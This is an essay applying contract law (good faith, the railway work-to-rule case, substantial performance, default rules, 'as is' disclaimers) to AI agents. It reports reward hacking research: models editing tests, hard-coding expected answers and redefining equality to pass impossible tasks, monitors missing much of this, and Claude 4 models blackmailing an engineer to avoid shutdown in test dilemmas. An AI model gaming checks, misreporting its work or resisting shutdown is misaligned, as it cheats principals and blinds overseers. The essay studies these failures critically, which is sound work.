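Leggatt gave three reasons for the traditional English reluctance to recognise a general duty of good faith. English judges prefer to solve particular problems of unfairness as they come up. They think parties should be free to pursue their own interests as long as they keep to the contract's terms. And they fear that a general duty would be too vague to rely on. Leggatt thought this last fear was unjustified, since working out what good faith requires is no more uncertain than interpreting a contract.

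Six weeks later the Court of Appeal was less receptive to good faith. Ricciardello reports in *Articles of good faith* that the court unanimously overturned a ruling that a hospital trust had broken its duty to cooperate in good faith by penalizing a contractor for service failures. As the Supreme Court of Canada later summarized the decision, good faith is not a general principle of English law, though courts may imply it in certain categories of contract.

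The English position is easy to defend for a contract that two sets of lawyers have negotiated. A company may have paid for a harsh right, and a general duty of good faith would invite the other side to ask a judge to soften it. English law already implies good faith into employment contracts and partnerships, where people depend on each other more. The argument from self-interest has little force for an AI agent, which is supposed to work for its principal. The worry about vagueness is more serious, because an agent could cite the "purpose" of a task to justify almost anything.

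### Why good faith does not override express terms

Leggatt answered that worry by saying that the duty comes from what the parties presumably intended, so they can narrow it in the contract. He doubted only that anyone would try to exclude honesty. An implied term also cannot contradict an express one, so good faith can affect how a party uses a clause but can't replace it.

A Canadian case from 1958, Mason v. Freedman, shows the difference between good faith and literal compliance. A man agreed to sell land and then regretted it. The contract let him cancel if he was "unable or unwilling" to remove a defect in his title, and he said his wife would not give up her legal claim to the property. He had not tried to persuade her. The court held that he could not rely on a problem he had caused himself. The cancellation clause remained valid, and a seller who had honestly tried and failed could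 presumably have used it.

Instructions to agents can contain escape clauses too. If a user says "skip any record you can't read", an agent that skips half the records without trying a second file encoding is acting much like the reluctant seller. But if the user asks for a one-paragraph summary, good faith doesn't justify writing two pages because the agent thinks she would be better informed, though it can tell her what the paragraph leaves out.

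### Following the railway rule book

In 1972 British railway unions told their members to "work to rule". According to *Secretary of State for Employment v ASLEF (No 2)*, staff gave some rules an unreasonably literal reading, such as the one requiring a driver to satisfy himself that his engine was in order. They ignored others, including a rule that they should make every effort to keep the trains running and prevent avoidable delay. They aimed to bring the system to a halt. The government wanted a court to order a ballot of the workforce. The union objected that nobody had broken a contract, according to MDWiki's *Secretary of State for Employment v Associated Society of Locomotive Engineers*.

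The Court of Appeal disagreed, although it held that refusing to work on Sundays and rest days was not a breach, even if staff did it to be obstructive, because they had no obligation to work on those days. Refusing overtime was a breach when the roster required a nine-hour shift. The work-to-rule was also a breach, but the three judges gave different reasons.

Lord Denning gave two reasons. The first was that the staff had misread the rules, which "must be fitted in sensibly the one with the other" and applied as people normally apply them. The second was motive: he thought a man who only obeys the rule book does nothing wrong if he acts in good faith, but when the disruption is wilful, "what makes it wrong is the object with which it is done."

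Lord Justice Buckley was willing to assume that the staff had broken no express term. He held that a wilful act can comply with the express terms of a commercial contract and still break an implied one if it defeats the contract's commercial purpose. The staff had to serve the railway faithfully within the limits of their contracts, but the railway could not demand extra hours or unsafe work.

Lord Justice Roskill put less weight on attitude. He said that, in theory, a person can perform a contract properly without goodwill and can break it despite honest and well-meant efforts. MDWiki summarizes the term he implied as a duty not to obey lawful instructions in a way so unreasonable that it disrupts the work.

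### When the performer has no hostile motive

A language model that games a test probably has no grudge against its user. Some of the judges' reasons still apply to it.

| Reason for finding a breach | Does it need a hostile motive? |
|---|---|
| Denning: the staff read the rules unreasonably | No. A reading can be unreasonable whatever the reader wants |
| Denning: the staff set out to cause disruption | Yes |
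| Buckley: a wilful act defeated the commercial purpose | Unclear. It should be enough that the performer knew the act would defeat the purpose |
| Roskill: the staff obeyed so unreasonably that they disrupted the work | No |

The entry for Buckley is uncertain because the union admitted its purpose, so he never had to consider someone who knowingly defeats the point of a contract without wanting to. His rule would probably not cover an honest misreading.

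English employment lawyers have tended to stress motive. According to Brightmine's *Industrial action*, employees may be in breach because their purpose is disruptive. In a later case about dock workers in Bermuda, the Privy Council distinguished between doing contractual work obstructively, which may be a breach, and refusing work outside the contract, which isn't. Thompsons' *Burgess and others v Stevedoring Services Limited* welcomed the decision as a retreat from Denning's approach but warned that the Privy Council's reasoning was too simple.

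For AI agents, Denning's first reason is the most useful of these. It doesn't require anyone to examine a machine's motives, and the agent can apply it by reading each instruction alongside the others. The Bermudan distinction also helps, because under it an agent does not act in bad faith merely by declining extra work that nobody asked for.

In the export task, an agent that hard-codes the expected output does what the railway staff did. It follows "the tests must pass" literally and ignores "export last year's orders", so it breaks the instruction on any sensible reading, even if it means no harm. If it then tells the owner that the export works, it is also being dishonest.

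### Tests that contradict the specification

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often models behave this way. The researchers took tasks from two coding benchmarks and had a model alter the tests so that they contradicted the written specification. In the "one-off" version, a single expected answer was wrong. In the "conflicting" version, a second test had a different expected answer, so no legitimate program could pass both. The agents' instructions gave the specification priority over the tests, so the researchers counted every pass as cheating.

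On the SWE-bench tasks, which span many files, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting versions. It cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off versions of the shorter LiveCodeBench problems. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

The one-off figure may be a little unfair to the agents. OpenAI's audit found that SWE-bench tests sometimes enforce requirements the description leaves out, so an agent could mistake the altered test for a genuine requirement. That mistake is much less plausible in the conflicting version, and GPT-5 still passed more than half of those tasks.

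The methods resemble those in the railway dispute quite closely. The agents were told not to modify the tests, and some modified them anyway. Others kept to the letter of the order. They wrote code that recognized a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it, or that counted how many times a function had run so that it could return two different results for the same input. Some redefined equality so that every comparison came out true. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a mixture of methods.

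Prompt wording had a large effect on how often the models cheated on the short problems. With two loosely worded prompts, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated on more than 85% of the conflicting tasks. One of those prompts told the agent to pass all the tests, which makes the cheating easier to excuse, but the other gave no such instruction. The strictest prompt told the agent to stop if it found a flawed test, explain the flaw and not shape its code to pass. That lowered GPT-5's rate to 1% and o3's to 33%.

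The same approach was much less effective on the larger projects, where a strict prompt lowered GPT-5's rate on the conflicting tasks only from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. Letting agents submit a phrase that ended the task and flagged it for a person worked better for some models. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

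Restricting access to the tests also helps. Hiding them brought successful cheating close to zero, but the agents then did worse on the ordinary benchmark. Read-only access avoided that loss and stopped the agents from editing the tests, but not from cheating in other ways. Checking for cheating afterward is less dependable, since models acting as monitors caught 86–89% of it on the short problems and only 42–65% on the larger projects.

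Later models still do it. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of an Anthropic system card (a company's published report on a model's behavior), gives results for coding problems and on-screen computer tasks that are impossible to complete.

| Model and task | No warning against gaming | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, coding | 37.5% | 20.0% |
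| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, computer use | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The tasks differ from those in ImpossibleBench, so the two sets of rates aren't comparable, and Anthropic has since released newer models. Mythos Preview gamed both kinds of task less often with the warning, but Opus 4.6 gamed the computer-use tasks more often with it. The summary also mentions models that explained away explicit limits "on narrow semantic grounds", which amounts to working to rule. It reports no sign of unexpected coherent goals, so a rule that required a hostile motive would probably miss most of this behavior.

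### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Both companies publish documents describing how their models should behave. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally and to attend to underlying goals and unstated standards. It wants Claude to work as a conscientious professional would, staying within what it has been asked and authorized to do. If Claude can't see how to do a task as specified, Anthropic would much rather it say so than get around a standard or safeguard.

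In the 2025 editions of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to respect both the letter and the spirit of instructions by following explicit instructions and reasonably addressing implied intent, without overstepping.

The two companies therefore want much the same thing, and both warn against overreach as well as literalism. They differ slightly in what they ask the model to look for. Implied intent is what this user wanted, like a term implied in fact, while an unstated standard could apply even if the user had never thought about it, which is closer to a term implied in law. The documents also differ in style. OpenAI relies more on ranked rules and worked examples, and Anthropic relies more on explaining its reasons and trusting the model's judgment.

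Publishing such a document doesn't show that models follow it. OpenAI had told its models to respect the spirit of instructions before it released GPT-5, yet GPT-5 gamed more than half of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. The rate fell to 9% when the model could hand the problem to a person, which suggests that it could often recognize the conflict but wasn't inclined enough to report it unprompted. Better scores on newer models would also need careful reading, because a model may behave well when it suspects a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

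## Substantial performance and small deviations

An agent can act in good faith and still deliver work that differs slightly from what its principal asked for. Builders often do this, and courts have developed the doctrine of substantial performance to deal with it. If the work departs from the contract only in minor ways, the customer still owes the price, less an allowance for the defects. Buyers of goods, by contrast, can often refuse anything that doesn't match the contract.

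### The all-or-nothing rule

The doctrine of substantial performance softens the rule for "entire" contracts, in which one side must finish the whole job before the other owes anything. Courts usually treat a contract to do a job for a lump sum as entire. The Law Reform Committee of South Australia's *Entire Contracts and the Rule in Cutter v Powell* (1986) describes a seaman hired to sail from Altona to London and back, who had agreed to claim no wages until the voyage ended. In London his employer refused to feed the crew and told them to go ashore. The seaman later refused to return to the ship and lost all his wages, a result the Committee called quite unreasonable.

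Legal authorities differ on how a contract can require complete performance and also tolerate defects. The Committee quotes the contract scholar Treitel's view that a truly entire obligation leaves no room for substantial performance. Judge Newey took the opposite view in *Holland Hannen & Cubitts v WHTSO*, as reported by isurv, saying that the test of complete performance "is in fact 'substantial performance'". Lord Denning gave a simpler answer in *Hoenig v Isaacs* (1952), treating the promise to finish the work as a term of the contract but not as a condition of payment, so that a customer can refuse to pay only if the breach goes to the root of the contract.

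### The pipe in Mr Kent's house

The best-known American case is Jacob & Youngs v. Kent (1921), which Open Casebook's *Part V. Performance and Non-Performance* reproduces. Jacob & Youngs built a country house for George Kent for more than $77,000. The specification required pipe made in Reading. Kent moved in after work stopped in June 1914, and the following March he learned that some of the pipe came from other factories. His architect told the builders to replace it, but most of it was inside the walls, and they would have had to demolish large parts of the house to reach it. They left the pipe in place and sued for the unpaid $3,483.46.

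The other pipe differed from Reading's only in the maker's name, which was stamped every six or seven feet. Kent's architect had inspected the pipe on arrival and not noticed the difference. The builders offered evidence that it matched Reading pipe in quality, appearance, market value and cost. The trial judge excluded that evidence and directed a verdict for Kent, but New York's highest court ruled for the builders, four to three.

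Judge Cardozo, for the majority, said that courts must weigh the purpose of the work, the desire it was meant to satisfy, the excuse for the departure and the cruelty of insisting on exact compliance. The pipe carried water equally well, a subcontractor had been inattentive, and correcting the mistake would have meant tearing down walls. He thought no formula could separate important defects from trivial ones. He also said that a builder has no general license to install whatever he considers "just as good", and that parties can still use clear words to make exact performance a condition of payment.

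Kent asked the New York Court of Appeals to reconsider because his contract also required the builders to replace defective work. The court answered in *Jacob Youngs, Incorporated v. Kent* (1921) that breaking this promise leads only to damages when the defect is trivial and innocent. An owner who cares about a brand should therefore state very clearly that payment depends on it.

Judge McLaughlin dissented, arguing that Kent had ordered Reading pipe and was entitled to it, even if his reason was "a mere whim". He quoted an earlier judgment that an owner who orders a plain Doric column need not accept a more elegant Corinthian one. He also thought the builders had been grossly negligent. Their superintendent had pointed out the requirement to the plumbing foreman when the first 1,000 feet arrived. The foreman then ordered more pipe without naming a maker, and nobody checked it. Cardozo was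 therefore rather generous in calling the mistake innocent. But McLaughlin's solution would have let Kent keep a sound house and the unpaid money over a defect that may have cost him nothing.

### Why a deliberate breach is different

Cardozo did not extend this leniency to a "willful transgressor", who must accept the penalty. If builders could knowingly substitute another brand and owe only the difference in value, they would do so whenever the substitute was cheaper and the difference hard to prove, and the specification would protect the owner very little. Withholding the whole balance does less to prevent honest mistakes, because the builder did not plan to profit from them.

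Section 241 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts lists five factors for deciding whether a failure is material, and one of them is the builder's attitude. A customer doesn't have to pay for work with a material failure that the builder hasn't cured.

| Factor in section 241 | Kent's pipe | Question about an agent's work |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the expected benefit the customer loses | Very little, if the brands were equivalent | Can the principal still use it as she intended? |
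| How well damages can make up for the loss | Easily, unless the brand mattered to him personally | Would a correction or a refund put things right? |
| How much the contractor would forfeit | The last $3,483.46 | What useful work would a rejection throw away? |
| How likely the contractor is to cure the failure | Unlikely, because of the walls | Can the agent fix it now? |
| Whether the contractor acted in good faith | The judges disagreed about how careless the builders were | Did the agent try to comply, and did it report the difference? |

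### How large a defect can be

English courts consider the nature of the defects and compare the cost of fixing them with the price. In Hoenig, a decorator furnished a flat, but a bookcase and a wardrobe were faulty. The owner had to pay the outstanding £350, less the cost of repairs. In Bolton v Mahadeva (1972), a heating system left the house too cold and gave off fumes, and the installer refused to correct it. isurv's *Bolton v Mahadeva* reports that at trial the installer won the price less the cost of repairs, but the Court of Appeal awarded him nothing.

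In *C Kirby & Sons v Sharman* (Court of Appeal, 1990), joiners were replacing the windows and doors of a house. After weeks of disorder, the owners ordered them off the site when the job was 75–80% complete.

| Case | Price | Cost of putting the work right | Share of price | Payment due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoenig | £750 | £55 | 7% | Price less £55 |
| Bolton | £560 | £174 | 31% | Nothing |
| Kirby | £5,850 | £1,931.79 | 33% | Nothing |

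These figures don't establish a cut-off, although one of the judges in Hoenig thought even that case was near the border. The system in Bolton also failed to heat the house, its main purpose, and this mattered as much as the percentage.

The result changes abruptly at the threshold of substantial performance. If the joiners had substantially performed, they would have been entitled to the price less the cost of putting the work right, about £3,918. Instead they received nothing and had to return a £1,000 deposit. Lord Justice Leggatt regretted that the owners would get the job for much less than the quoted price, and advised the joiners to ask for stage payments in future.

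The harsh rule lets a householder withhold the whole price, which gives her a strong means of bringing a builder back to finish. But it can also give her valuable work for free. The Law Reform Committee of South Australia describes a compromise that the English Law Commission proposed in the 1980s. The builder would be paid what the work was worth to the customer, up to a proportionate share of the price, unless the parties agreed otherwise.

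### Repair, loss of value or a modest sum

When the price is due, a court still has to value the defect. Cardozo set Kent's allowance at the difference the defect made to the house's value, which he expected to be little or nothing. He accepted that the cost of replacement is the usual measure, but not when that cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

The House of Lords' *Ruxley Electronics and Construction Ltd v Forsyth* (1995) added another possibility. Mr Forsyth had ordered a swimming pool with a maximum depth of 7 feet 6 inches. The finished pool was 6 feet 9 inches at its deepest and 6 feet where people would dive. It cost £70,178.74, including its enclosure. The trial judge found that the pool was safe for diving and that the missing depth had not reduced its value. Providing the agreed depth would have meant demolishing the pool and building another for £21,560, and the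 judge doubted Forsyth would do this. The judge awarded him £2,500 for loss of amenity, meaning the enjoyment he had lost.

The Court of Appeal awarded the full £21,560 instead, but the House of Lords restored the smaller award. Lord Jauncey compared the case to a house built with one course of yellow bricks where the owner had ordered blue. The owner still has a usable house and has lost only the pleasure of seeing blue bricks, so awarding him the cost of rebuilding would give him far more than he lost.

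Lord Mustill explained why the damages shouldn't be zero either. People often pay for things that please them but don't raise the value of their homes, and economists call this extra personal value the consumer surplus. If courts ignored it, a builder could disregard the customer's wishes whenever an average buyer would not care. Forsyth's lawyer objected that judges would be choosing figures arbitrarily. Lord Bridge replied in the House of Lords that it was illogical to compensate a loss nobody could price by awarding a rebuilding cost that Forsyth would never pay.

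The rebuilding cost was about 31% of the price, almost the same ratio as in Bolton. The cases raised different legal questions, and the customers also got different results. Forsyth could swim in his pool, while Mahadeva's heating was ineffective. But small awards can encourage careless work, and the Law Gazette objected that inadequate compensation "puts a premium on bad building".

### Goods that fail "in any respect"

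Section 2-601 of the Uniform Commercial Code is much stricter about goods. If they fail "in any respect" to conform to the contract, the buyer may reject them all, accept them all, or accept some commercial units and reject the rest. If Kent had bought Reading pipe from a merchant and received another brand, he could have sent it back without proving it was worse.

Cardozo gave two reasons for treating goods and buildings differently. A seller can take back rejected goods and usually resell them, but a builder cannot remove his labor from the owner's land. A large building also has so many details that some small deviation is almost inevitable, while a buyer can reasonably expect simple, uniform goods to match their description.

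The strict rule has exceptions. A seller may be able to replace defective goods in time, and a buyer who receives goods in installments can generally reject an installment only if a defect substantially impairs its value. The buyer must also act in good faith, so she may not be able to use a trivial defect as an excuse to get out of a contract with a bad price.

A file from an AI agent is usually more like goods than a building, because the principal can discard it and ask for another. A new database design becomes more like a building once other programs depend on it. It makes sense to inspect an agent's work strictly on delivery and to tolerate small defects more readily once correcting them would disrupt other work.

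### What an agent may change

Substantial performance deals with the consequences of a departure from instructions but doesn't give anyone permission to depart. If the principal names a charting package, an agent that deliberately uses another is like a builder who knowingly installs the wrong pipe, even if the charts look the same. If she left the choice open, picking a package is not a departure.

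Sometimes an agent can't comply exactly, perhaps because the package no longer works. It should normally raise the problem before switching, but a substitution that is easy to reverse may be acceptable if the agent reports it clearly. The report should state what the principal asked for, what she received and why they differ. Kent learned of the pipe about nine months after the work stopped. If someone had told him when it arrived, the plumbers could have exchanged it before closing the walls. An agent that discovers its own accidental departure and hides it can no longer claim that the failure was innocent.

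Whether a substitute is equivalent depends on what the principal wanted the original for. Cardozo noted that a substitution may matter more in art than in something purely useful. Two charting packages may draw identical charts, but if the principal chose one because her staff know how to maintain it, the other isn't equivalent for her. The agent may not know her reason, so disclosing the substitution is more important.

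In the export task, a file missing three of 10,000 orders is 99.97% complete, but its total may not match the shop's accounts, which is a serious defect for the accountants. A slightly different file name is trivial unless their software looks for the exact name.

### All-or-nothing scores and graded review

Many coding benchmarks treat a task as an entire contract, with all-or-nothing scoring. A program that passes *k* of *n* tests scores 1 if *k* = *n* and 0 otherwise, whereas a simple graded score would be *k*/*n*. The choice of scoring can greatly change the results. On ICAE-Bench, the best model passed more than a third of the test cases, but every model passed all the cases on fewer than 3% of the projects.

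If a developer trains an agent on these scores, the scoring method affects the agent's incentives. Suppose 20 tests check the shop's export and one contains the wrong tax rate. A correct export passes 19 tests. All-or-nothing scoring gives it 0, while an agent that also hard-codes the wrong answer that test expects gets 1. Graded scoring gives the correct export 0.95, so cheating gains only 0.05.

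Graded scoring, however, also gives 0.95 to an export that passes 19 of 20 sound tests but fails the one that checks whether the accountants' software can open it. An agent trained this way may learn to collect easy points and neglect the requirement that matters most. All-or-nothing scoring rewards finishing the job but gives the agent no credit for progress on a task it can't yet complete.

A reviewer can weigh defects by importance, as METR's maintainers did when they separated poor code quality from broken functionality. But if the reviewer's opinion is used as the reward, the agent may learn to make its work look good or to hide flaws the reviewer would penalize.

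The legal rules suggest a scoring scheme in which work that fails an essential requirement gets zero and other work loses points in proportion to its defects. A concealed departure would lose more points than the same departure reported openly, which would give the agent a reason to be honest even when its work is imperfect. Someone would still have to decide which requirements are essential. This argument is based on incentives, and only a training experiment could show how well the scheme works.

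### When redoing the work is cheap

Cardozo's main concern was waste, since replacing Kent's pipe would have destroyed good walls for almost no benefit. That argument is much weaker when an agent can correct a file in minutes for a few cents. If, for example, a misnamed column would cost the accountants $5 of their time and a corrected export would cost $0.50, the agent should fix the column even though the file is usable.

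The concern about forfeiture is also weaker for AI agents. A builder who loses the final payment has already paid for materials and labor. An AI agent has no wages to lose, and its provider commonly charges by subscription or by use whether or not the result is right, so the customer may pay for both the defective work and the correction.

Rework still has drawbacks that don't appear in the provider's bill. The owner may have to check the new version, and the agent may introduce another error. These problems are worse once other people have started using the file, so small defects are hardest to excuse just before delivery, when the agent can still correct them without taking anyone else's time.

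## Choosing and enforcing defaults for AI agents

Contracts and AI agents differ in who chooses the defaults and how they are enforced, which is a problem for the whole comparison with contract law. Legislators and judges choose the defaults for contracts, and courts enforce them. The developer of an AI agent chooses most of its defaults through training and standing instructions, and no court can fine the agent for ignoring them. A provider that charges the same for a wrong file as for a right one also has less to lose from its agent's mistakes than a builder who may forfeit his final payment.

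### Defaults that people want and defaults that make them speak

In 1989 the law professor Ian Ayres and the economist Robert Gertner contrasted two ways to choose a default. A majoritarian default is the term most parties would have agreed on, so only those who want something else have to write it down. *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law* (Boardman, 2013) defines a penalty default as one that fills the gap in a way that at least one party would dislike. This gives that party a reason to reveal what it knows by agreeing on a different term.

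One of Ayres and Gertner's examples was a contract for the sale of goods that omits the quantity. American courts will supply a reasonable price if the parties left it out, but not a quantity, so the default quantity is effectively zero. The parties wouldn't want that default, and they can specify a quantity far more easily than a judge can work one out.

Another example is the 1854 English case *Hadley v Baxendale*. A carrier was late delivering a mill's broken crankshaft, and the mill stood idle in the meantime. The court refused to award the lost profits because the carrier had no reason to know that the mill would have to stop. Under this rule, a customer with an unusually urgent parcel has to tell the carrier, who can then charge more or take extra care.

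Boardman notes that scholars disagree about which rules, if any, are penalty defaults. The crankshaft rule could also be majoritarian, since most late parcels don't stop a factory and most customers wouldn't want to pay for that risk.

Both kinds of default are useful for agents. Suppose a company's agent books travel, and an employee asks for a train to Leeds on Thursday. If 95 of every 100 employees want standard class, a standard-class default means that only five have to specify a class, rather than the 95 who would have to if the default were first class. The default can simply follow what most employees want here because a wrong guess does little harm and the employee will see it on the booking.

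Suppose a manager tells the agent to cancel the software subscriptions nobody uses. The agent can see who logs in, but only the manager knows that one neglected program holds the company's tax records. Under a penalty default, the agent would cancel nothing until she approved each subscription by name. She doesn't want to keep all of them, but the default makes her supply a fact the agent can't look up. The agent has to tell her it is waiting for her approval, or she may assume the job is done.

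In practice this is close to asking a question, but the agent doesn't have to estimate its own chance of being wrong, which was the weak point in the formula for deciding when to ask. The developer can set the default in advance for actions such as cancellation and deletion. In the export task, a majoritarian default could determine the new file's name, while a penalty default would keep the old exports in place until the owner said which folder to delete.

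Sometimes the agent knows more than the principal, because it has a record of the checks it ran and the principal usually doesn't. If a grader treats every unreported check as skipped, the agent has a reason to report the checks it ran. The grader must also compare the report with the record.

Economists justify defaults by their effect on the parties' joint welfare. In *Democratic Defaults*, Stone describes a consent-based view, under which a default may serve other aims as long as it leaves the parties free to set their own terms. That view would allow a developer to choose a cautious default partly to benefit outsiders, such as customers whose details are in a file. The default would be harder to defend if the principal had to search through several menus to change it.

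Some gaps have no single best term. Ben-Shahar (2009), in *A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules*, gives the example of a missing price, where any figure that helps one side hurts the other. He explores filling such gaps with the term the stronger party would probably have obtained. An agent claims nothing for itself from its principal, so this problem mainly arises between user and provider, for example over who pays when the agent has to redo a job. The provider is usually the stronger party, so Ben-Shahar's criterion would often make a small customer pay for the repeated work.

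### The case for sticking to the text

Robert Scott, the critic of the Commercial Code whom Hillman answered on trade usage, would leave much less to defaults. In *Contract Theory and the Limits of Contract Law*, Schwartz and Scott (2003) argue that the law of business contracts should do nothing but help firms maximize their joint gains. They believe firms commonly prefer judges to keep to the ordinary meanings of words and to treat a document that looks complete as complete, so judges should consider little other evidence unless the parties ask for more.

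A firm with hundreds of contracts can tolerate an occasional wrong reading if disputes are cheaper to settle and their results easier to predict. Schwartz and Scott also think lawmakers overestimate how many useful defaults they can write. A good default has to be simple, suit very different deals and depend only on facts a court can easily discover. Firms write bad defaults out of their contracts, so the only effect of those defaults is the cost of removing them.

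Contextualists, who want judges to consider context beyond the text, reply that words can mislead a reader who ignores how the parties used them. In the horse meat case, a judge who read "minimum 50%" literally might have enforced a bargain that neither trader had in mind. Contextualists can also point out that a text-only rule makes parties spend more on drafting. Since both camps would let most parties choose the other method, the practical question is which default fewer parties would have to change. Bernstein's evidence from grain and cotton arbitration favors interpretation based on the text, but those traders had detailed written rules to rely on.

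Schwartz and Scott limit their theory to corporations with at least five employees, limited partnerships and professional partnerships. They exclude, for example, a retired teacher who owns and runs a gift shop. Someone who types a one-line prompt is usually in the teacher's position, even if she works for a large company, because she hasn't drafted the text carefully. A text-only default suits her poorly, but it suits an engineering team that gives the agent a reviewed specification and tells it to build exactly that. The team's agent should report a gap instead of filling it.

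Their distinction between rules and standards is also useful for agents. A rule settles the answer in advance, while a standard, such as delivery in a "reasonable" time, leaves the performer some discretion. They would use a standard only where the performer's likely choices would increase the joint gain and not just its own. If told to use "a suitable format", an agent trained to pass tests might choose one that passes the tests without considering what the accountants need. A specific rule is safer until the agent's training rewards producing a usable file.

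### An agent that pays no damages

Schwartz and Scott consider enforcement by far the most important thing the state does for contracts. They also describe contracts that firms keep without legal enforcement, because a firm that cheated would lose more in future business or reputation than it gained. An AI agent has no money, career or reputation to lose. It can't be sued, and it may not remember the job next week. If an implied term matters only because whoever breaks it stands to lose something, the comparison with AI agents fails.

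I would not go that far, since an implied term also describes what good work is, and people often do good work when nobody would catch them doing it badly.

The mover may walk around the vase because she is thinking of her wages or because she doesn't want to break it. But a developer still needs something that makes the agent act on the implied term.

| Possible substitute | When it takes effect | Main weakness |
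|---|---|---|
| Training | Before the job | The developer can't foresee every situation |
| Automated graders | During training, or when the agent delivers | They can miss whatever nobody thought to test |
| Human review | Before the principal relies on the work | It takes time, and reviewers overlook hidden faults |
| The provider's liability | After a loss | The provider's terms usually exclude most of it |

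### "As is" terms

The provider's liability is the closest substitute for damages, but American law lets sellers easily exclude implied warranties. Under section 2-316 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a seller can disclaim the warranty of merchantability if the disclaimer mentions merchantability and, when written, is conspicuous. A disclaimer of fitness for a particular purpose must be written and conspicuous. Words such as "as is" normally exclude both warranties. These rules cover goods, and it is often unclear whether they apply to software supplied as an online service.

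British law is stricter. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business selling goods to another business can exclude the terms on quality and fitness only as far as is reasonable, and a similar test applies to exclusions in a supplier's written standard terms. Under the Consumer Rights Act, a trader can't exclude the equivalent terms for digital content sold to consumers.

OpenAI's December 2024 terms for individual users outside Europe are typical of what providers offer. OpenAI supplied the service "as is" and disclaimed fitness for a particular purpose, as far as the law allowed. It also capped its total liability at the greater of $100 and the amount the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months.

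Business customers often get little more. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) explains that suppliers' disclaimers often cover what an agent does as well as what it says, even when the customer configured the agent correctly. Most contracts also exclude losses such as lost profits and lost data. A shop that pays $200 a month could recover at most $2,400 under a cap of one year's fees, even if the agent destroyed records that cost $10,000 to rebuild. If the contract excludes lost data, the shop might recover nothing.

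The customer may also have no right to see the logs needed to explain what the agent did. Clifford Chance thinks customers who spend enough can negotiate better terms, and expects suppliers' standard commitments to improve as they did for earlier online software.

Providers have a reasonable argument for some limits on their liability. They can't know whether a customer will use a cheap subscription to draft birthday cards or run a payroll, and unlimited liability would raise the price for everyone. But a provider knows much more than its customers about where its agent tends to fail, and a blanket "as is" clause gives it no reason to tell them. A penalty default would make the provider liable for a weakness unless it had specifically disclosed it. The EU directive on digital content already has a similar rule for consumers on departures from normal quality.

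Providers have reputations and future sales to protect, so they have a reason to prevent failures that customers notice. They have less reason to prevent hidden faults. If an export omits three orders, the owner may not find out for months, and may then blame the accountants' software.

### Graders and reviewers

A grader can do part of a judge's work by applying an unstated standard to finished jobs and lowering the reward for those that fall short, across thousands of training tasks before the agent serves customers. TestJack's tests for inferable requirements could serve this purpose, although its developers used them to audit benchmarks. Automated tests cover only what their author included, so they can't consider unanticipated situations as a judge can. A model acting as grader is more flexible but less reliable. In ImpossibleBench, for example, the monitors missed much of the cheating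 on larger projects.

Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less useful. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore putting more work into methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

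Clifford Chance recommends human review of any agent action with legal, financial or regulatory consequences. This makes sense when the contract offers little compensation, because review can prevent a loss that the customer would otherwise bear. But review is expensive, so a principal needs some idea of which agents require the most supervision.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggested that an advanced system's willingness to seek human input might indicate whether its goals match its principal's. A system whose goals differ loses more from correction, by its own measure, so it should be less willing to invite it. They noted that simply counting requests wouldn't work, because the system could ask about harmless matters and keep quiet about the rest. A useful signal would have to depend on what the system asked about.

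### Whether trained norms reach new situations

Training is the only substitute that can influence an agent when nobody is checking. Its value depends on whether norms learned in one setting carry over to others. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this after Claude 4 models misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They concluded that the main cause was safety training that consisted mostly of ordinary chats without tools and did not carry over well to agents that used tools.

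Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehavior rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
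| A larger set of those examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice data is the most interesting because it looks least like the tests, since the user faces the dilemma and the model only advises her. Training on it also gave the best overall result on a broader automated audit. Training on near-copies of the tests was less dependable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations very unlike them it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

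The quality of the explanations mattered a lot. To produce the advice data, Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. Without the rewriting, the misbehavior rate was 19%, nearly as high as with no extra training.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In a further test, the benefits of training on such documents survived later reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness, so this result is weaker evidence about what would happen after long training on ordinary coding tasks.

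These results support teaching an agent the reason for a default along with the default. An agent that knows card numbers are dangerous in the wrong hands has some basis for leaving out passport numbers too. But an unstated term in a work instruction can be subtle and specific to one trade, unlike the rule against blackmail, which nearly everyone accepts. The researchers also don't claim their methods would stop a model from learning to game its rewards when training encourages it, and that gaming is the failure behind hard-coded test results.

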